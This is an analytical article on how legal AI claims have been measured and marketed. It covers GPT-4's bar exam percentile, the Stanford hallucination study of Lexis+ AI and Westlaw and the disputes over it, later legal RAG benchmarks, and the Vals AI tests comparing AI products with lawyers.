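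In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. As DiResta summarises it, wrong answers do not necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. On that reading, a company may lawfully sell a legal research tool that sometimes cites the wrong case, but it could break the law by advertising that the tool never does.

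## The bar exam score announced for GPT-4

Unlike DoNotPay's slogan, OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 was based on a test. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI announced the model with a bar exam score in the top 10%. The announcement, *GPT-4*, put the score of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. The same passage described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations, but the percentile made the news, including in the Forbes headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar".

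### How GPT-4 took the exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 points from six essays, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates use a file of facts and a small library of legal sources to write a document such as a memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273. A strong score on one part can make up for a weak score on another.

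Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* how they ran the test for OpenAI. Katz and Bommarito had also built the Supreme Court forecasting program. For the multiple-choice part, the team gave GPT-4 an official practice exam several times and averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI checked its training data and reported that the questions were not in it.

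The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 exam. The team split each question into its sub-questions and gave them to the model one at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, then agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on each part, or 70%, which the team converted into 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance points. Adding 157 points for multiple choice gave a total of 297, compared with the 298 OpenAI reported.

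The test was not independent, because the other two authors worked for Casetext, which was selling a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. One of them, co-founder Pablo Arredondo, said the model heralded "a new age in the practice of law", according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). To their credit, the team put the essay answers and their marks online, so anyone could mark them again.

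### One score, four percentiles

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam, so a score of 298 has no official percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where OpenAI's figure came from. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists sources for its other exam percentiles, but none covers the bar exam. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its own similar exam until 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart and at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

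The two charts differ because many people who fail in July try again in February, and repeat takers tend to score lower. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois were repeat takers. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on a July one. OpenAI's figure fits the February chart, although that does not prove OpenAI used it.

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it changes with the group even when the score stays the same. Martínez's estimates for GPT-4 are:

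| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on assumptions, because the NCBE does not publish the full distribution of first-time takers' scores. Martínez assumed those scores followed a bell curve around their average of about 287.6 points. GPT-4 scored only about ten points above that.

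The step from the third row to the fourth shows how the percentile moves. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 62 score below 298. About 31 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing the 31 who failed leaves 69 people, of whom 31 scored lower than GPT-4:

31 / 69 = 0.449, or about the 45th percentile.

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but in the article's own table that figure belongs to a score of 300.

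The 15th percentile for written work is probably too low. To estimate it, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 out of 200 on the written work, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed because of high multiple-choice scores, and they wrote worse essays than GPT-4.

The right row depends on the question. In remarks quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends usually comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, but with those who passed when the question is how it compares with actual lawyers. Martínez acknowledges that even the second comparison has a weakness, because candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark. A high percentile therefore means less here than on a test that decides who gets into a selective university.

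An announcement that gives a percentile without naming the comparison group leaves readers to assume an ordinary one, though OpenAI could reply that people who sit the exam in February are test takers too. The technical report also described its percentiles as "conservative", meaning that it used the lower end when a score covered a range of percentiles. But the published bar exam figure matched the group, out of the four, against which GPT-4 ranked highest.

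### The uncertain essay marks

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Changing the prompt made more difference, with GPT-4 scoring 70.9% when the prompt only asked for an answer and 79.5% when it included worked examples. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers on this part of the exam.

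The essay marks are much less certain. Official graders use a detailed list of points for each question and train together by marking about 30 anonymous sample essays until their marks agree. The two authors who marked GPT-4's essays reported no such list or training, and they knew whose work they were reading. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" published by state bars. Maryland's examiners say theirs are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect ones, so outsiders can't tell what marks those answers received.

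Converting essay marks into points adds more uncertainty. Official examiners rescale the marks so that their average and spread roughly match those of the multiple-choice scores, whereas the totals from Katz's team are consistent with simple proportional scaling. The team acknowledged that it could not reproduce official grading. It tried to mark conservatively, and colleagues who looked at a selection of the answers gave them the same marks or higher.

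Small grading errors can change GPT-4's percentile a lot because so many candidates score near the middle. If its written work deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. Such errors are much less likely to change the pass. To fall below 270, GPT-4 would have to lose more than 28 of its 140 points for written work, with an average mark below 3.4 out of six instead of 4.2.

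### What the exam measures in a model

Martínez's correction concerns GPT-4's rank among the candidates. Construct validity is a separate problem, because passing the exam is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model trained on so much text has inevitably seen questions close to those in the exam, even if not the exact ones, and can therefore succeed with shallower reasoning than a student would need. OpenAI's check for copied questions does not address this problem. Kapoor and colleagues add that the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. Martínez also points out that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text that it effectively took an open-book exam.

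GPT-4's results by subject suggest that its abilities differed from those of students. Students found torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, one of the easier subjects and averaged 71%. GPT-4 scored 64.9%, and on about 15% of the torts questions it ranked the correct answer last of the four. In contracts it scored 88.1%, against 70% for students. Each subject had fewer than 30 questions, so these results are only weak evidence of a difference.

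The performance tests are the best evidence that memory alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4's whole score. They supply all the law a candidate needs and come with a warning against relying on remembered cases. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on them than on the essays, but its average mark was the same. However, there were only two of these tests, and the same two authors marked them. Since 2025, researchers have checked more directly by testing models on lawyers' actual tasks.

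The exam's value as a test of people is also in dispute. According to FindLaw, critics had complained for years that it tested obscure doctrine more than lawyers' work. A replacement exam puts more emphasis on practical skills. In May, NCBE (2026) announced that ten jurisdictions would introduce it in July 2026 and that 50 planned to adopt it by July 2028.

### The size of the gain

The result is still large despite both objections. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5, and its total was above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd. OpenAI's announcement had also overstated GPT-3.5's percentile, so the corrected gain is still 60 percentile points, compared with the 80 originally reported.

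In 2022, after an earlier model came close to passing the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, Katz and Bommarito wrote that a model could pass it within 18 months. GPT-4 did so the following March.

### Exam scores of newer models

GPT-4's score is now only of historical interest. In March 2026 the legal research company Descrybe tested newer models on an NCBE practice exam with the same name as the one Katz and colleagues had used. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) gives 187 correct answers out of 200 for ChatGPT 5.2, 184 for Gemini 3 Pro and 177 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4's best result in Martínez's tests, 79.5%, was already at the 87th percentile of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half of the exam. The newer models' scores, from 88.5% to 93.5%, would put them in or near the top 10%, so OpenAI's claim has probably come true for that half.

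Descrybe ran the test to promote its own product, and that product got all 200 questions right. It had no reason to flatter its rivals, so their high scores are more believable than its own. But the company could not rule out that any of the systems had seen the questions in training, as LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) notes. The three general-purpose models gave 52 wrong answers in total, 49 of them with no sign of doubt. Descrybe also used a model from the GPT-5.2 family to grade the reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, argues that language models cannot reliably grade legal reasoning without human examiners.

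Models have also improved on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). GPT-4 scored 163 in 2023, around the 88th percentile. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a model that answered every question on an official test correctly. When Ku stopped the leading models from reasoning before they answered, their accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points.

The most useful series of results on written answers comes from the University of Maryland, where law professors grade models' final exams on the same curve as their students'. The earlier GPT-4-turbo earned grades from B+ to D. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B in spring 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 earned two A+s, a B+ and five grades in the A range, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*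 (2026).

The professors suggest that progress may have levelled off, but warn that eight exams are too few to be sure. o3's lowest grade was also due to a Supreme Court decision that changed administrative law after the model's training data ended. The top three models were also close on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench* listed them between 88.3% and 88.6% in October 2026. Scores that close could mean that the models have stopped improving on these tasks, or that the test no longer measures the differences between them.

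Results from Japan are more mixed. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) describes a specially trained model that passed under the exam's original question format and official scoring, but its developers left the essay part for later work. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave essays by older models an average of 25.6 out of 100. The model o3, which had earned three A+s in Maryland, averaged about 30. The grading scales are not comparable, but the Maryland grades would have led a lawyer in Tokyo to expect much better essays.

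## Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucination

OpenAI reported GPT-4's percentile without stating the comparison group, and later in 2023 legal publishers made claims about hallucination in their own AI products without defining the term. On October 25, LexisNexis (2023) announced that any US customer could now buy Lexis+ AI, a research chatbot with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In November, Thomson Reuters launched a rival, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. One of its officials said, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The company had also bought Casetext, whose assistant CoCounsel supposedly "does not make up facts".

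*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from three of these publishers' tools. The publishers disputed the result, partly because they meant something narrower by "hallucination". Readers had easily missed this narrower meaning. The full headline of LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) included the phrase "hallucination free answers", although LexisNexis had promised only hallucination-free citations.

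### How the tools answer a question

All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. A chatbot without RAG answers from what it absorbed in training, as in a closed-book exam. Suppose a lawyer asks whether police in California may search a car without a warrant because the driver has no licence to show. A typical RAG system works like this:

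1. It converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages in its database with similar embeddings.
2. It filters the results and puts the best passages into the language model's prompt, together with the question.
3. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.
4. The product may then check the citations. LexisNexis uses Shepard's, its service for tracking how later courts have treated a decision.

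The search can fetch an irrelevant case because its wording resembles the query. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) suggests this happened because the court's order, about 900 words long, used the word "judge" nine times and concerned a plaintiff named William Luther.

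The system can also retrieve a valid case that describes law no longer in force. In answer to a trial question excluded from the results, Lexis+ AI gave the wrong standard for reviewing abortion laws. It cited a decision that no court had overturned, but took its answer from that decision's discussion of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Checking whether the cited decision was still good law would not have caught the mistake.

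Finally, the model can misread the right case. On the car search, Lexis+ AI answered that police could look where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It relied on an older decision, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool made similar mistakes. It stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held about repaying fraudulent loans, and attributed a policy to a court when the judge had only described the defendant announcing it.

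### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked each tool 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They preregistered the study in March 2024, publishing their questions before collecting the results, so they could not later drop questions that the tools answered well.

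People with legal training graded each answer as one of the following:

- Accurate: the answer is correct and its citations support its main points.
- Incomplete: the tool refused, gave something irrelevant, or made correct statements without citing any authority.
- Hallucinated: the answer contains a false statement, or cites a source for something the source does not support.

A fourth grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

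| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than 17% |

GPT-4, answering without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. RAG therefore seems to help, but the Thomson Reuters tools also avoided some errors by not giving a full answer. Among complete answers, 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools responded directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

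Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated. Suppose both tools make errors at the same rate per word. Lexis+ AI's answers avoided hallucination 83% of the time, so the expected rate for answers of Westlaw's length is

1 − 0.83^(350/219) = 0.26, or 26%.

By this rough estimate, answer length explains about half of the gap between 17% and 33%. That doesn't help the lawyer much, because a longer answer contains more statements to check.

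### The dispute over the test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. It did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Daniel Ho, a co-author, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool.

Critics still had good reason to object to the study. It quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without saying that he was talking about the Westlaw tool. One of its examples of a bad answer was Ask Practical Law AI's response to a question about why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had not dissented, and when Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool the same question, it correctly answered that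 she had not. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for this kind of research.

The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran the same questions on it in late May. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. It was more than twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, so the critics were right that the first comparison had been unfair, but testing the Westlaw tool made the hallucination problem look worse.

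Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, suggested in a Legal Current post that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. The 202 questions were not a random sample of customers' questions, so the rate in everyday use may not be 33%. However, trick questions do not explain the result, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and often hallucinated on general research questions too.

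Chance does not explain the gap either, because with 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Westlaw's hallucination rate runs from about 26% to 40%. Different scoring may account for part of it. If Thomson Reuters did not treat incomplete answers as errors, the study's comparable figure would be 67% instead of 42%, still far below 90%. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the company did not release its test data, a complaint made in a commentary quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

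LexisNexis also objected. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company and had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". He said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that a new version, released in late April, fixed many of the problems.

LexisNexis disputed the study's grading but still advertised its results. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) announced that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at "More Than Three Times" the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, and LexisNexis acknowledged in the advertisement, but not in its headline, that a true head-to-head comparison was difficult. Lexis+ AI's rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's research tool. The accuracy claim depended on the disputed grading,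 because an answer counted as accurate only if the graders had found no hallucination in it.

### What "hallucination-free" promised

In the same advertisement, LexisNexis wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A link means the company has matched the reference to a document in its database. The promise could hold even for the answer about searching a car, because the link to *Lopez* works, even though it leads to the decision that proves the answer wrong. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer and still be hallucination-free.

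Thomson Reuters used "hallucination" in more than one sense. In the "nearly zero" interview, Dahn added that the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". But in a December 2023 press release, the company defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would include an invented rule attached to a real case. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposed talking about "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. That is sensible, and would have made the original advertising easier to test.

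*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. A legal statement has warrant if the source cited for it exists, supports it, applies to the situation, is up to date, and has the legal force the answer gives it. A dissenting judge's opinion, for example, does not have the force of a binding decision.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Whether the answer counts as a hallucination depends on which claim the checker tests:

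| Claim about the answer | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cited rule exists | Look it up | True |
| The rule is about appeal deadlines | Skim it | True |
| The rule says 30 days | Read it | True |
| This person has 30 days | Read the neighbouring provision and compare it with the facts | False |

A person who believed the chatbot and had not appealed by day 40 might give up a case that was still open. LexisNexis's promise about linked citations covers only the first row, but a client needs the last row to be right. Taranukhin and Shwartz also treat a blanket refusal as a failure when the law supports a useful answer. They tried their standard on 18 answers they had written themselves, which shows how a grader could apply it but not how often real products fail.

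By February 2025, Thomson Reuters was also warning, in its guidance on testing, that no product built on a language model is 100% accurate and that cited sources sometimes "simply corroborate the wrong answer" (Thomson Reuters, 2025). A lawyer therefore has to read the sources and then check them with other research tools. The company argues that tests should measure how often lawyers reach the right answer after this checking, and how long it takes them. It imagines one product whose first answers are 92% accurate, rising to 97% after 18 minutes of checking, and another that starts at 89% but reaches 99.9% after ten minutes. The second product is clearly better, even though its first answers are less accurate.

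This is a reasonable criticism of the Stanford test, which measured only the first answer. Thomson Reuters also objects to scoring systems that treat a useful answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. But the two products in its example are hypothetical, and a buyer would need the real figures for Westlaw. According to the guidance, lawyers grading complex answers disagree about 25% of the time, so both the company's 90% figure and the researchers' 33% figure should be treated with caution.

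### Measurements from 2026

The products in the Stanford test are now old. According to LLRX, LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. The newer advertising also uses vague terms. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* promotes CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which specifies neither a task nor an error rate.

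Lawyers have continued to report that these tools cite real cases for propositions the cases do not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this as a frequent problem with the AI tools from both publishers, and in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. These reports show that such errors still happen, but not how often.

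The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). It covers a different task, comparing the laws of all 50 states, which LexisNexis says its software can do "in minutes" instead of weeks. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and used a survey by Labor Department lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

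Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, but it found only 29% of the laws. A lawyer would find a missed law much harder to catch than a false "yes".

These figures also call for some caution. Ho co-wrote this study too, and his team was comparing the products with its own tool, STARA, which scored 83%. The researchers then found that the Labor Department's lawyers had overlooked many laws. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%, but they made that correction only for STARA. They did check a sample of the other tools' disputed "yes" answers and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right, so a full correction would probably not raise Westlaw's score much. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question also forced the researchers to cut background information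 that the other tools received.

Accuracy can also depend on how a lawyer phrases the request. On 24 of the questions, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50. Half of its answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. None was a commercial product. They asked questions in English about the European Union's data protection law and in French about a national civil code. Depending on the system and the set of questions, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

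Even with a fixed definition of hallucination, the rate depends on whether the tester counts claims or answers. When GPT-5 used keyword search on the data protection questions, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. But each answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers included at least one that was unsupported or contradicted. A seller could truthfully advertise that 98.5% of the system's claims were supported and leave out the 20% figure.

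Das and colleagues also did a narrower count, which included claims that the evidence contradicted but not those that merely lacked support. On this count, the share of faulty data protection answers from GPT-5 with an embedding search fell from 36% to 5%. The size of that drop is uncertain because some systems scored worse on the narrower count than on the broader one, which should be impossible if both counts treated the same claims the same way.

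False premises were a bigger problem here than in the Stanford test. When GPT-5 with keyword search answered a legal expert's questions about data protection, it hallucinated in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions, compared with 16% for general ones. The wording of the questions may explain why the two tests differed. One Stanford question asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. An example question from Das and colleagues has the false but plausible premise that companies must file their privacy assessments in a public registry.

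RAG systems must also handle searches that miss the case they need. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, isolated this problem with a multiple-choice test in which models read part of a court opinion and chose what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

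Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions where none of the holdings offered was correct, a lower rate than any of the general-purpose models. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was available, compared with less than 8% for each of the others. A seller could reduce a research tool's hallucination rate in the same way, by having it decline more questions. A lawyer would notice the lost correct answers only if the seller published both the hallucination rate and how often the tool declines questions it could have answered correctly.

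## Independent comparisons of AI systems with lawyers since 2025

The best evidence that AI products can do legal work comes from tests in which lawyers did the same tasks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published two such tests in 2025. In the February test, at least one product scored higher than the lawyers on four of seven tasks. In the October test, three legal research products and ChatGPT all scored higher than the lawyers on questions about US law.

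The Vals AI studies were much better tests than the contests that ROSS, CaseCrunch and LawGeex paid for or ran. Law firms wrote the questions and model answers, and the sellers did not see the questions beforehand. But the studies were not fully independent. Vals AI disclosed a customer relationship with at least one seller in each study, and it let every seller remove its own results before publication.

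### Seven everyday tasks

For the February report, eight law firms supplied more than 500 examples of their work. Cognia Law, an outsourcing company, recruited lawyers of average ability to do the same tasks without generative AI. The lawyers had two weeks, and some questions came with documents of 100 to 900 pages. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) notes that the lawyers did not know they were in a study, because the work arrived as an ordinary client request.

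Vals AI split each reference answer into separate checks and used a language model to mark whether each response passed them. The 30 data extraction questions, for example, had 204 checks. On most tasks, the score is the percentage of checks passed. The company estimated that marking everything by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
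|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Marking changes to contracts | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 65.0% | – |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | – | 80.2% | 66.9% |
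| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

A dash means the seller did not enter the task or withdrew from it. The products clearly beat the lawyers at summarizing documents and answering questions about them. Their lead in data extraction is doubtful, because each score has a margin of error of about three points and the four products averaged 70.4%, slightly less than the lawyers. The lawyers were much better at marking changes to contracts. The products were six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

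In the extraction task, Vals AI asked for all the text disclaiming warranties in a contract. Every product found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three, an error that a hurried reader could easily miss.

### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI's October *VLAIR* report (2025) covers legal research. Law firms contributed 200 questions, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. In July 2025, the company put the questions to ChatGPT and to products from Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions with any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

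Accuracy counted for half of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers averaged 71%, while ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80%, according to Above the Law's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal And General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

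An accuracy score of 80% means that the answers earned 80% of the available points, not that four in five were right. Graders gave three points for a correct answer, two for a correct answer with minor errors, one for a correct answer with serious errors, and none for a wrong or missing answer. A product would score 80% if four-fifths of its answers earned three points and the rest earned none. It would also score 80% if 40% earned three points and 60% earned two, and then every answer would reach the right conclusion. The lawyers had a lower average than the AI products but fewer zeros, so a client who mainly wants to avoid a completely wrong answer might still prefer the lawyers.

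The lawyers lost some points for brevity. One question was whether the FTC has authority over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers gave a short answer based on the statute and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The longer answer was better here, because the short one could have misled an association that fell within an exception.

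Another question asked about the remedies available in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers scored 100% and the products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised that the question was about the sale of securities, while some of the products answered as if it were about real estate.

The test conditions probably helped the AI products. Every question specified which body of law to search, and the lawyers had no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Artificial Lawyer argues, in an analysis reproduced in Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published*, that lawyers with a strong incentive to keep researching would have done much better. But nobody asked the products follow-up questions, as a real user could have. The test also left out finding sources for a particular argument, which is a large part of preparing a case.

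### How withdrawals raise an average

LexisNexis took part in the February study but withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report. It kept only its entry for legal research, which Vals AI had moved to a separate study, and then did not appear in that study. Harvey withdrew from the task on researching company filings, and vLex, which makes Vincent AI, withdrew from the chronology task. vLex also agreed to join the October study but left before publication.

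Suppose five products enter a test in which lawyers score 74%. The products score 60%, 68%, 72%, 78% and 82%, an average of 72%. If the sellers of the two weakest products withdraw, the published average becomes

(72 + 78 + 82) / 3 = 77.3%.

The products now appear to beat the lawyers, although none of them has improved. The average would rise even if all five products were equally good, because sellers whose products happened to do badly on these questions would be the most likely to leave.

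But withdrawals probably do not explain Vals AI's main results. On questions about documents, the four products that stayed averaged 82.8%, and LexisNexis would have had to score below 20% to pull the average below the lawyers' 70.1%. On summaries, even a zero from LexisNexis would have left the five products' average above the lawyers'. In October, vLex's accuracy would have had to be below about 35% to erase the AI products' lead over the lawyers.

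The missing results matter more to a lawyer choosing a product. The October results omit Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex, which Above the Law describes as the three largest AI legal research platforms. The report therefore cannot show whether the Westlaw and Lexis tools in the Stanford hallucination study had improved.

A withdrawal does not prove that a product did badly. vLex said the October test was not designed for "enterprise AI tools". Other companies have complained that products change in the months between testing and publication, though the companies that stayed in the tests faced the same delay. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that readers would take LexisNexis's withdrawal as damning, "rightly or wrongly".

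vLex did advertise the results it had allowed Vals AI to publish. vLex's *Vincent AI Meets or Exceeds Human Benchmarks in Legal GenAI Benchmarking Study* (2025) announced that Vincent AI had finished ahead of the lawyers, or within the margin of error, on four tasks out of five. That is accurate, but vLex had entered six tasks, and on the fifth, marking changes to contracts, Vincent AI was 26 points behind.

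### Law students working with AI

Vals AI compared software with unaided lawyers, but most lawyers who use AI will edit its output. Randomised trials measure the effect of working with AI by assigning some people to use it and others to work without it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first such trial of legal analysis. Law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

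A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning led the study of 127 students at two law schools, and its plan is in a public registry. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. Graders marked the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them.

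This is stronger evidence of a benefit than a seller's contest because the participants were randomly assigned their tools. But they were students, and an experienced lawyer has less to gain from a good first draft. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) promoted the study as Vincent AI's "third consecutive independent test" and stressed that the tool had hallucinated less than both o1-preview and the students. The October results, published seven months later, did not name vLex.

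Schwarcz and colleagues then had about 100 students work through a legal problem in stages to examine whether students who use AI learn less. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early did not reduce students' later understanding of the law. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early did better later, even without it. It also discusses the risks of using AI to revise legal analysis, so the benefit may depend on the stage of the work.

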